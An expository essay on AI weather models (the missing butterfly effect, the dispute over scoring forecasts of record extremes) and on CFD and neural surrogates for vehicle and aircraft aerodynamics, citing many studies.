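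It is surprising that backcasts work at all. In a metal bar, a ripple of temperature with k waves per unit of length fades in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat. In reverse, the ripple grows as e^(+κk²t), so tiny errors grow too, and the finest ripples grow fastest. Friction and mixing in the atmosphere also erase small differences, which a backwards calculation has to recreate. Chaos makes this worse. In the three equations that Lorenz published in 1963, errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a physical simulation backwards, its numbers soon grew out of control.

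The networks also lacked what Palmer calls the real butterfly effect, in which smaller disturbances grow faster. To test for this, the researchers started groups of forecasts from almost identical states and measured how quickly the forecast winds diverged. In ICON, a weather model used by the German Weather Service, and in PlaSim, a simplified climate model, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, differences of every size grew at about the same exponential rate. The networks were still chaotic, but only in the way Lorenz's three equations are. When the starting differences were large, the networks and the physical models behaved alike, so the missing effect matters less for forecasts made from today's imperfect measurements.

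### Leaving out the small scales

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a system small enough to know completely, the two-scale Lorenz 96 model. Eight slow quantities X_i stand for the large-scale weather, and each is connected to 32 fast ones, Y_{i,j}. With the parameters they chose, the equations are

dX_i/dt = X_{i−1}(X_{i+1} − X_{i−2}) − X_i + 20 − Σ_j Y_{i,j},

dY_{i,j}/dt = −100 Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2} − Y_{i,j−1}) − 10 Y_{i,j} + X_i.

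The constant 20 drives the system, as sunlight drives the weather, and the terms −X_i and −10Y_{i,j} act like friction. The sum in the first equation represents the effect of the small scales on the large ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of identical design. Half forecast and half backcast. Half learned from only the slow quantities, and half from all 264. The networks used time steps equivalent to about 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours of weather. Each learned from nine million examples, equivalent to about 600 years, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

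The networks with the least information made the best forecasts. At 4.5 days ahead, the network with all 264 quantities and the shortest step had errors in the slow quantities about seven times as large as those of the network with only the slow quantities and the longest step. But the more detailed network behaved more like the real system. Small disturbances grew rapidly in it, at close to the true rate, and its backcasts diverged. In the coarser network, errors in the slow quantities grew at about an eighth of the true rate, and backcasting worked.

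The coarse network can't satisfy the closure condition exactly, because the next value of X_i depends on fast quantities that it doesn't have. But it can learn their average effect for a given state of the slow quantities. Physical modelers have to write a formula for that effect. Such formulas are a leading source of error, so a finer grid usually helps because it needs fewer of them. For a network, including the fine scales mostly adds a way for its own errors to grow. The network with all 264 quantities gets the fast ones slightly wrong at every step, and those errors soon spoil its predictions of the slow ones.

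Hassanzadeh and colleagues then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hour. Forecasters normally use the 24-hour version for the long steps and the others only to fill in the hours between, so nobody had reported how well the hourly version performs on its own. The forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with hourly steps. With hourly steps, small disturbances also grew much faster, and grew fastest at the smallest scales, much as they do in ICON.

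Part of that drop could instead come from the error a network adds at every step, since two days take 48 hourly steps, while 9.3 days take only nine or ten daily ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the hourly version can behave unphysically near the poles and creates small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and they don't claim that it shows the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 experiment is better evidence for their explanation because it separates the two causes. At the shortest step, a network with only the slow quantities still behaved much like the coarsest one, while errors grew rapidly in a network with all the quantities.

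This result doesn't extend the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Small eddies still affect the real atmosphere, and a network that leaves them out can't predict what they will do. Its slow error growth is therefore a poor guide to that limit.

### Disagreements about the missing butterfly effect

Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect. In a second study, published in 2026, they found that networks of very different designs also lack it, including some that generate ensembles. They also found that some apparent butterfly effects were rounding noise from graphics processors and shrank or vanished when the same model ran on an ordinary processor.

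Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree with Selz and Craig that the effect is missing, but disagree about why. Selz and Craig suspected the training data, particularly the way a reanalysis merges observations with a model. The PlaSim and Lorenz 96 data involve no such merging, yet networks trained on coarse versions of them also lack the effect. This is good evidence that merging is not needed to produce the problem, though it could still contribute.

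In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (September 2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with four other ensemble models: GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM combines a physical model of large-scale flow with a neural network for smaller processes. The forecasts covered five days from 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. In all four models, the differences between members shifted to larger and larger scales, as they should. Selz and Craig had found no realistic shift of this kind in single-forecast networks such as Pangu-Weather. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the spread soon grew about as fast as in the IFS ensemble.

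Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still lack the rapid early growth at small scales. Their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM, whose members differed too little at 400 km and did not catch up. In the other three models, the members already differed about as much at that scale as the IFS members did, and those differences were at their maximum from the start, so they could not grow. Chen and colleagues also examined the spread of ensembles as the models produce them, whereas Selz and Craig, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues, added tiny disturbances and tracked their growth. A model could have a realistic spread and still respond wrongly to a tiny disturbance. Results from a single starting date can't show how common either behaviour is.

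Chen and colleagues also found that a model can forecast accurately and still get the physics wrong. GenCast, AIFS and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, but unlike the IFS ensemble, they did not move it from small scales to large ones. In GenCast and AIFS, energy built up at the small scales instead.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A network trained on past weather might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in the past. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported such a failure in *Science Advances* in 2026, in a study summarised in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). Zhang's team took the records for heat, cold and wind at each place in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and looked at later occasions when those records were broken. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, underestimated how often records were broken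 and by how much. They did worse than HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physical model, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues inferred that AI weather models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

Critics object that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. The AI models had learned to give a central estimate of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES gives one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 40 degrees in the town that will reach either 36 or 42. A perfect forecast of the mean would be 39, so it would never predict a record, even though the chance of one is 50%.

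The scoring added to the problem, because some of the measures were calculated only from occasions when a record was broken. The table shows the scores of three forecasts for the same town over many such days, half of which reach 36 degrees and half 42. Lower scores are better, and the ensemble's squared error is calculated from its average forecast.

| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days only | CRPS, all days | CRPS above 40 degrees, all days |
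|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 every day | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 42 every day | 18 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Half the members 36, half 42 | 9 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When only record days are scored, forecasting 42 every day scores best, even though it gives a false alarm half the time. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The last column shows the CRPS after raising every value below 40 to 40. This score ignores differences between ordinary temperatures but still counts false alarms. The ensemble, the only one of the three forecasts that gives the true odds, scores best on it.

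In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang (who led the original study) and colleagues found that the choice of score does change the ranking with real forecasts. They compared Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora with HRES from 708 starting times in 2022. HRES tended to win on scores that count only the records that occurred, and the AI models generally won on scores that also count false alarms. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their errors were misses, while HRES predicted records more often and most of its errors were false alarms.

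One of those scores, the threshold-weighted squared error, is itself biased, because it penalizes a false alarm more than a missed extreme of the same size. With a threshold of 40 degrees, a forecast of 38 on a day that reaches 42 gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 on a day that reaches 38 gets 12. A city that fears a missed heatwave far more than a needless warning might reasonably prefer HRES to a forecast that does better on this score. A probability forecast would be more useful still, because the city could then decide how large a risk justifies a warning.

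An AI model whose forecasts are always too low can still provide useful information, if its forecast of 39 reliably means an even chance of 42. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tested for this by converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method. The converted forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than those from HRES in most settings. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that they fitted the method to the same data they scored it on, so the result shows the forecasts' potential, which a forecaster might not achieve on new data.

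### Two tests with ensembles

Two papers from October 2026 avoid the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They defined a record separately for each grid cell, month and hour, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They treated ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each physical forecast, as the actual weather.

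Between 39 and 45 percent of the records, depending on the lead time, were above the forecasts of every member of the IFS ensemble. The share was 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was above every IFS member's forecast both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen's, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

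These shares again count only record days, so an ensemble could lower its share by predicting records everywhere. The AI ensembles didn't do that. Three days ahead, records occurred about 3 percent less often than WeatherNext 2 predicted, and 48 percent more often than the IFS ensemble predicted. On the Brier score for records, which counts every day, WeatherNext 2 did 24 percent better than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen did 21 percent better. The statistically corrected IFS ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but it predicted too many, so the correction improved its Brier score by only 14 percent.

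Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts of cold and wind as well as heat, up to ten days ahead. They compared four AI ensembles on a coarser grid: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast. Their main score was the CRPS beyond the record, as in the table's last column, calculated against ERA5. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34 percent better than the IFS ensemble for heat and 34 to 41 percent better for cold. At ten days, their advantage shrank to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. For wind at two days, three of the models scored 16 to 19 percent better, while GenCast-mini scored 29 percent worse.

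They then moved the threshold beyond the old record, measuring the distance in units of how much each place's yearly extremes normally vary. At two units beyond the heat record, the AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts rose to between 55 and 62 percent. But only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

Most of the heat advantage came from avoiding false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99 percent of the gain at the record threshold came from cases where no record was broken. When a record was broken, its ordinary CRPS was 3 percent worse than that of the IFS ensemble. For the most extreme cold, by contrast, all four models did better on the events that occurred. Assigning a low probability to records that don't happen is useful, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how severe the next heatwave will be.

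The two tests give the same ranking for heat, but partly for opposite reasons. The IFS ensemble predicted too few records in Wessel and colleagues' test, but predicted the most extreme heat about eight times too often in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test. The tests use different thresholds and different data to define what happened. Van Velthoven and colleagues say that, because the old records come from ERA5, part of the AI advantage might come from a mismatch between the climate of ERA5 and that of the IFS.

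How well AI models compare with the IFS ensemble on record weather depends heavily on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. When they switched from ECMWF's analysis to ERA5, their AI models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's analysis, three of their four AI models generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at forecasting the heat record. Each model tends to do well against the kind of data it was tuned on.

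Thermometer readings provide a better test. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations and found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 percent better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7 and 16 percent better. This is the strongest evidence that AI ensembles can forecast local heat records at least as well as a leading physical one, although it covers a single year. The original finding is better supported for wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on the wind records that occurred, whichever data they used.

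### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

A local record can be well within the range of a network's training data. London had never recorded 40°C before 2022, but global training data include many such temperatures from places like Seville. To find out whether a network can predict events more extreme than any it was trained on, researchers have to retrain it without the strongest events and then test it on those events.

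Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues did this for tropical cyclones in 2025. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, including Sun, cite the study as evidence that AI models can't forecast extremes without precedent in their training data. They also report that networks can learn from similar events in other regions, so a storm without precedent on one coast may still resemble storms from elsewhere in the training data. A physical model may also get an unprecedented storm wrong, but its equations apply to both strong and weak winds. It is not known whether the missing small scales explain the networks' failure.

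Even with ordinary training, AI models often predict a cyclone's path correctly but get its intensity wrong. Beucler and colleagues show that Pangu-Weather and GenCast gave broadly realistic tracks for the first few days of Typhoon Saola in 2023 but had trouble with its intensity. The networks may have learned this error from their training data, ERA5, which misrepresents the intensity of tropical cyclones. A small additional model that estimated intensity from the forecast conditions around the storm recovered much of the skill. The forecasts therefore contained information about the storm's intensity that was missing from their wind speeds.

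### Checks for a user

Someone who has to choose between such models for a particular purpose can make five checks.

1. Compare forecasts of the same kind, a single forecast with a single forecast that has the same aim, or an ensemble with an ensemble. Include a physical ensemble with a statistical correction, since that is close to what many weather services actually issue.
2. Define the event and choose the score before looking at what happened, and count every day. Then look separately at misses, false alarms and how often events with a stated probability of 30 percent really occur.
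3. Use measurements from instruments where possible. Otherwise, repeat the comparison with two sets of reference data and see whether the ranking survives.
4. Test on years after the training data end. If the concern is an event without precedent anywhere, ask how the model does when similar events are missing from its training.
5. Look at the quantity, place and lead time that matter for the decision. WeatherGen's advantage on heat records three days ahead was 21 percent worldwide, but only 1 to 2 percent in Australia and the southern middle latitudes.

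### What the networks still take from physics

AI weather models do not solve the equations of air flow during a forecast, but they depend on physical models that solve them. One physical model produced the reanalysis they train on. Another supplies the starting state for most of them, because millions of scattered observations do not by themselves give the wind and temperature at every grid point. ECMWF's *50r1 AIFSv2 data seminar* (2026) lists the same operational analysis as the starting point for ECMWF's physical and AI forecasts. The physical system also supplies the small differences between the starting states of ECMWF's AI ensemble.

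A change in the physical model can therefore affect the AI model. Before upgrading the IFS in May 2026, ECMWF trained the AIFS further on data from a prototype of the new version. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained single-forecast model did better than its predecessor when both started from the new analysis and were judged against it.

Some newer systems, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, aim to forecast directly from observations. Beucler and colleagues note that even these use observational products that contain physical modelling, and warn that if physical models deteriorated, so would the data and starting states for AI models. Anyone who wants a similar surrogate for another system needs a long, detailed record of its behaviour or a simulator good enough to produce one.

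## Testing designs in a virtual wind tunnel

The air behind a moving car is turbulent, and nobody can predict where a particular eddy will be ten seconds from now. Engineers can still predict the car's drag, often before the car is built, using computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of fluid flow numerically. CFD is a good test of how much a forecaster can do without exact prediction, because engineers can check its results in a physical wind tunnel.

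### Why drag is easier to predict than an eddy

Drag is the force with which the air holds a car back:

F = ½ ρ U² A C_d.

Here ρ is the density of the air, U the car's speed and A its area seen from the front. The drag coefficient C_d depends mainly on the car's shape. With a frontal area of 2.2 square metres and a C_d of 0.25, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) has a drag of about 300 newtons. Engineers express small differences in C_d as drag counts of 0.001 each. For this car, one count is 1.2 newtons, or 0.4 percent of the drag.

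Each eddy changes the force for a moment, but a car's range depends on the average force over a whole journey. An engineer can therefore add up the pressure and friction over the car's surface and average the total over time. Volkswagen's aerodynamicists simulate four seconds of flow and average the drag over the last two, according to *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (Jacob, Mrosek and colleagues, 2025). The simulated eddies don't match the real ones in place or time, but the average drag is still accurate if the eddies have the right statistics.

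The engineer doesn't need a measured starting state either. In *DrivAerML* (2024), Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues simulated 500 variants of the DrivAer, a realistic car shape that many research groups share. They started each run from an arbitrary state and discarded the results until that state no longer affected the forces. They then averaged the drag until its statistical error fell to 1.5 counts. Such an error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the averaging time, so halving it takes about four times as long. The horizon formula sets no limit here, because the engineer needs the average drag, not the flow at a particular moment.

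An average can still mislead if the flow has more than one long-run state, as in multistable chaos. *Towards a Standardized Assessment of Automotive Aerodynamic CFD Prediction Capability* (Page and Walle, 2022) summarises a benchmark on the Windsor body, a simplified car. In experiments on the car without wheels, the wake has two stable states, and some simulations gave a lopsided pressure on the rear face. If the two states are mirror images, the drag is the same in both, but a short run could give the wrong average side force.

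### The cost of resolving every eddy

CFD starts from the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of fluid. For air well below the speed of sound, whose density hardly changes, they are

∇·u = 0,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity divided by the density. The first equation requires as much air to enter any small volume as leaves it. In the second, the left side is the acceleration of a parcel. The right side gives the two causes of that acceleration, differences in pressure and friction with the neighbouring air. The term (u·∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own variation in space, which lets eddies of different sizes affect one another.

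The Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, compares the strength of that term with friction. For a car 4.5 metres long (L) moving at 30 metres per second (U), with ν = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, Re is 9 million. Friction is then far too weak to smooth out the large eddies, so they break up into smaller and smaller ones.

The turbulence theory used above for the weather gives the size η at which this stops. An eddy of size ℓ has a speed of about (εℓ)^(1/3), where ε ≈ U³/L is the rate at which energy passes down the scales. Friction takes over when the eddy's own Reynolds number falls to about 1, which happens at η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4). Therefore

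L/η ≈ Re^(3/4) ≈ 164,000,

and the smallest eddies around the car are about 0.03 millimetres across. A grid that resolves them in all three directions needs about Re^(9/4), or 4 × 10^15, points. This is a rough figure, because it assumes equally fine turbulence throughout a cube as long as the car. But even if it is ten times too high, the problem is enormous. Storing the velocity and pressure at 4 × 10^15 points for a single instant would take more than 100 million gigabytes.

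Ashton and colleagues used about 160 million cells, some 25 million times fewer than full resolution would need, and describe this as current industrial practice. In *Extreme Scale Automotive Aerodynamic Simulations*, Larsson, Grover and colleagues (2026) used up to one billion cells to simulate the DrivAer on the Frontier supercomputer. Full resolution would require cells about 160 times smaller than these in each direction. Smaller cells also require shorter time steps, so the computation would grow by a factor of several hundred million. Ashton and colleagues expect full resolution to remain computationally impractical for decades.

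### Three ways to treat turbulence

Direct numerical simulation resolves every eddy. Large-eddy simulation resolves the large ones and uses a formula for the effect of those smaller than a cell. Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS), which needs the least computation of the three, calculates only the average flow and resolves no turbulent eddies.

Averaging the equations introduces an unknown term. If the velocity is an average U plus a fluctuation u′, then the average of its square is U² plus the average of u′². Wind failed the closure condition because of this last term, which a turbulence model estimates. Many models do so by replacing the viscosity ν with ν + ν_t, where ν_t is large wherever eddies mix the air strongly. They calculate ν_t from the average flow, using further equations with constants chosen to fit experiments.

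The estimate works best where air flows smoothly along a surface. It is least reliable in separated flow, where the air detaches from the surface and becomes turbulent, as in the wake of a car. Carmakers therefore often use hybrid methods, which apply an averaged model in the thin layer of air next to the body, where the eddies are tiny, and resolve the large eddies in the wake. The table follows Ashton and colleagues' account of the costs for a full-size car.

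| Method | Eddies it resolves | Practical use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct numerical simulation | All | Unaffordable for decades |
| Large-eddy simulation | Large ones everywhere | Unaffordable down to the surface; demonstrated, but not routine, with a model for the air next to it |
| Hybrid | Large ones in separated flow | Routine, from overnight to a few days |
| RANS | None | Routine, within a few hours |

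### From a drawing to a road test

Ashton and colleagues' work with the DrivAer shows the usual sequence.

1. Prepare the geometry. They varied one base car by changing 16 dimensions within realistic limits.
2. Divide the surrounding air into a mesh of cells. The layer of cells next to the car was 0.75 millimetres thick, and they put extra cells in the wake, under the car and around the mirrors.
3. Choose a turbulence model. They chose a hybrid one.
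4. Run the simulation and average the forces. A typical run took about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores.
5. Compare a base case with a physical tunnel. They used measurements that Ford had made in the Pininfarina tunnel in Italy.
6. Measure the finished product on the road or, for an aircraft, in flight. A research shape like the DrivAer never gets this far.

The simulated pressures along the top and underside of the car were mostly close to the measured ones. The simulated wake inside the front wheel was narrower than in the tunnel, and the vertical force was also somewhat off. Ashton and colleagues attribute the differences to simulating an open road when the measurements came from a tunnel. In both cases, the wheels didn't turn and the cooling inlets were closed, so even a perfect match would have left some of the real car's drag untested.

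### Where the errors enter

*On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry* (Spalart and Venkatakrishnan, 2016), written by two Boeing engineers, lists errors at every stage of a simulation. Imported geometry can contain thousands of surfaces with gaps and overlaps. Users rarely repeat a calculation on a finer mesh to see whether the answer changes, and they often can't tell whether the solver has converged. For one test wing, several programs found more than one steady flow at the same angle, depending on where the calculation started. Real wings can also have more than one, but the engineers believe some of the computed flows don't exist in reality.

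Separated flow causes the most trouble. *Comparison of RANS and DES Methods for the DrivAer Automotive Body* (Ashton and Revell, 2015) traces the failure of averaged (RANS) models to the layer of air that has just left the surface. The models predict too little turbulence there, so the layer mixes too slowly with the surrounding air and the predicted region of recirculating air behind the car is too large. In the Windsor benchmark, every RANS simulation got the pattern of pressure on the rear face wrong. Resolving the large eddies helps, but the hybrid methods that do this have other faults. *Comparative Study of the Use of Finite Volume Method and Lattice Boltzmann* (Knaus, Haff and colleagues, 2025) reports that one hybrid model made the air leave the DrivAer's surface too early because its eddy-resolving part intruded into the layer of air next to the body.

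Public benchmarks show how much the results depend on the user. *Overview and Summary of the First Automotive CFD Prediction Workshop* (Ashton and van Noordt, 2022) compares 53 sets of results from nine groups. The results varied widely, and more so for the estate version of the car, which has more separated flow, than for the fastback. For the second workshop, the organisers supplied meshes to make the results easier to compare. *Towards a Standardized Assessment of Automotive Aerodynamic CFD Prediction Capability* (Hupertz, Lewington and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 65 results from 22 participants still varied greatly, even with the same mesh and turbulence model. Some hybrid simulations matched the measured flow very well, while others that used almost the same approach gave very different results.

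The best results can be very accurate. Flexcompute's *Flow360’s Supreme Drag Prediction with Ultra-Fast Speed at AutoCFD4* reports that the company's RANS simulation for the fourth workshop came within two drag counts of the physical measurement, which is less than one percent for a car with a C_d of 0.25. However, this is a vendor's account of its own product, and the company had set one coefficient of the turbulence model to better capture separation over the roof. That setting may not suit another car.

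Engineers can often predict the difference between two designs better than the drag of either, because errors common to both cancel. Ashton and Revell's hybrid simulations didn't match the measured drag perfectly, but the trends between the DrivAer's body styles agreed very well with experiment. For airliners, *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (2024) describes predicted differences as acceptably accurate near cruising conditions and wherever the flow stays attached. Absolute values remain difficult to predict, as do differences in other conditions, such as when an aircraft has its flaps out. Most simulations that Spalart and Venkatakrishnan show for this case err on the dangerous side by overestimating the wing's maximum lift.

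The two Boeing engineers doubt that even unlimited computing power would solve all these problems. A user could then resolve every eddy and do without a turbulence model, but any errors in the geometry would remain. Participants who used the same mesh and model also got different results, which suggests that much of the error comes from their choices. An AI that always chose as well as the best participants could therefore predict drag better than most users do now, without a faster computer.

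### Boeing's wings and Virgin's racing car

Boeing tested far fewer wings in wind tunnels as computational fluid dynamics (CFD) improved, but its published figures differ. In Boeing (2003), the vice president in charge of the 7E7 (later the 787) said the company had tested more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 and would probably test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. Boeing (2004) gave up to 60 for the 767 and fewer than a dozen for the new aircraft. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a presentation by one of the company's chief engineers, includes a chart showing 77, 38, 18, 11 and 11 wings tested for successive airliners. A year later, in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009), Ball gave about 77 for the 767 and seven for recent models such as the 787.

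The number fell by a factor of between four and eleven, depending on which figures are right. Much of the drop was due to CFD, which let engineers reject weak designs before building them. But Ball also mentions that the price of tunnel testing had soared, which would have been a reason to test less even without CFD.

Total tunnel testing fell much less, by about half according to Ball. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan's account helps explain why. Boeing trusted CFD most for the shape of the wing at cruising speed, where the air stays attached. A new wing still needed about a year of round-the-clock tunnel time for flaps, control surfaces, ice, failures and noise. These tests involve many combinations of settings and often separated flow. A tunnel is also cheaper than CFD once engineers need hundreds of conditions, because they can change the angle or speed of a finished model in moments, while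 CFD needs a new simulation for each change.

Virgin Racing went further with its first Formula 1 car, the VR-01, which it launched in February 2010. The other teams combined computer simulation with tunnel tests of scale models, according to RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010). Virgin's designer, Nick Wirth, used simulation without a tunnel, mainly to save money. Motor Sport Magazine's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?* puts the team's 2010 budget at 45 million euros, tiny by the standards of the leading teams, and lists avoiding tunnel work among the biggest savings.

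Wirth also designed the 2011 car using CFD alone, and it failed to close the gap to the leaders. In June 2011 the team parted with him and dropped that approach. His cars raced, so CFD was good enough to produce a working Formula 1 car. Their lack of speed is weak evidence against CFD, since a new team with so little money would probably have been slow with a wind tunnel too. But a racing team has to beat rivals who can use both methods, so a good forecast may not be enough.

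### Learned surrogates for CFD

A learned surrogate can replace a CFD run of many hours with a calculation that takes seconds. Its task is easier than that of a network that forecasts the weather, because it doesn't step through time and so can't build up errors from one step to the next. It takes the shape of a car and returns the average pressure on the surface, or just the drag, in a single calculation.

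The training examples are shapes with their CFD results. *DrivAerNet++* (Elrefaie, 2024) describes the largest public collection, which has 8,000 car designs with different rear ends, wheels and undersides. These simulations used RANS on meshes of about 24 million cells, so a network trained on them also learns the errors of RANS. Ashton and colleagues' 500 hybrid simulations are more accurate but cover variants of only one car.

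Older surrogates fitted a smooth function to a few design parameters, such as the angle of the rear window. They still work well when data are scarce, but not when designers can change the shape freely. According to *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026), researchers moved from networks that take pictures of cars as input to ones that take points or meshes on the surface. They have since added neural operators, which learn to turn one continuous field into another and don't depend on a particular grid. *CarBench* (2025) compares how well eleven models predict the surface pressures in DrivAerNet++, but leaves out drag and lift.

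Jacob and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 343 simulations from five of Volkswagen's development projects. Stylists and aerodynamicists had altered these cars freely during their normal work. The researchers trained two networks on 274 of the simulations and tested them once on the other 69. Volkswagen's own network divides the space around the car into 128 × 32 × 32 cells and takes as input the distance from each cell to the nearest point on the car's surface. The other, a commercial product, is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points of a surface mesh.

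Volkswagen's network had an average error of 2.3 drag counts, and the commercial one had an average error of 3.8. The worst errors were about 17 counts, or 7 percent of the drag at a drag coefficient of 0.25. Both networks gave an answer in under two minutes, while a simulation took about 20 hours on 960 cores.

An aerodynamicist mostly wants to know whether a change to the current design will help. Both networks predicted this correctly about 77 percent of the time, which is useful but far from reliable, since guessing would be right half the time. If a new mirror saves one count, an error of 2.3 counts can easily make it look worse than the old one. But a larger average error doesn't always make these predictions worse. On one project the commercial network was off by 9.1 counts on average and still got the direction of the change right for all seven test cars.

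Jacob and colleagues recommend using such networks to explore many designs before simulating the most promising ones. A wrong prediction can then waste a simulation or miss a good design, but it won't by itself lead engineers to produce a bad car. The reported errors are relative to CFD, so they don't include any error in the simulation itself. The test cars came from the same projects as the training cars, so the results don't show how well the networks would do on an entirely new car.

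### Unfamiliar shapes

In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested five networks on cases unlike those in their training data. All five had learned from 436 of Ashton and colleagues' simulations. The new cases were other road cars from DrivAerNet++, quarter-scale SUVs, and two simplified shapes, the Ahmed and Windsor bodies.

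The researchers measured the error in the predicted surface pressure as a share of the pressure field's overall size. Errors ranged from 4 to 28 percent on new variants of the familiar car, and from 58 to 204 percent on the four unfamiliar groups. A network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100 percent, and the trained network did worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of network and group.

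The researchers then fine-tuned each network by continuing its training on ten simulations from the new group. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from scratch on those ten simulations alone. The table gives the percentage errors in pressure for Transolver, one of the better networks. Before fine-tuning, its error on the familiar car was 4.2 percent.

| New group | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Trained from scratch | Familiar car after fine-tuning |
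|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ cars | 102.0 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 35.0 |
| Quarter-scale SUVs | 73.3 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 41.4 |
| Ahmed body | 104.1 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 27.2 |
| Windsor body | 79.4 | 25.5 | 42.7 | 33.3 |

Ten simulations helped a great deal, but the earlier training often didn't. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons across the five networks and both pressure and friction. Fine-tuning also made the networks much less accurate on the car they had already learned. Nerrise and colleagues largely prevented this by mixing old simulations into the new training. For Transolver on the DrivAerNet++ cars, the error on the familiar car then rose to only 9.6 percent instead of 35.0 percent.

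If these networks had learned the general laws of air flow from one car, they should have needed much less training on another. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of shape. The groups also differ in speed, scale, solver and turbulence model, so a network could have learned something correct about air flow and still make predictions that don't match a different simulator's results. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch equally rarely for the SUVs and the Ahmed body, even though the SUVs were more similar in shape to the car used in the earlier training.

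A better pressure map doesn't guarantee a better drag figure either. One network fine-tuned on the SUVs had lower errors in both pressure and friction than the version trained from scratch, but nearly three times the error in drag. Drag is a small difference between large forces on the front and back of the car, so small errors in the same direction can add up to a large error in drag. A surrogate meant to predict drag therefore needs to be tested on its drag predictions.

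### How much faster the networks are

A speedup also depends on what the network is compared with. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline, such as a needlessly slow version of that method. The review also found that researchers tended not to publish negative results. These findings are a good reason to distrust large speedups reported in that period, though they don't show that the networks were useless.

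Some later studies make fairer comparisons. Jacob and colleagues kept the test cars out of training, and Nerrise and colleagues checked whether the earlier training helped. Neither study shows how common such precautions have become.

The standard methods have improved too. Volkswagen's factor of 600 comes from comparing two minutes with 20 hours. Flexcompute reports that its RANS simulation took ten minutes on 48 graphics processors, so a network that takes two minutes would be only five times faster. This comparison isn't fair either, because Volkswagen's simulations resolve large eddies and RANS doesn't. A fair comparison would match the methods in accuracy, hardware and cost.

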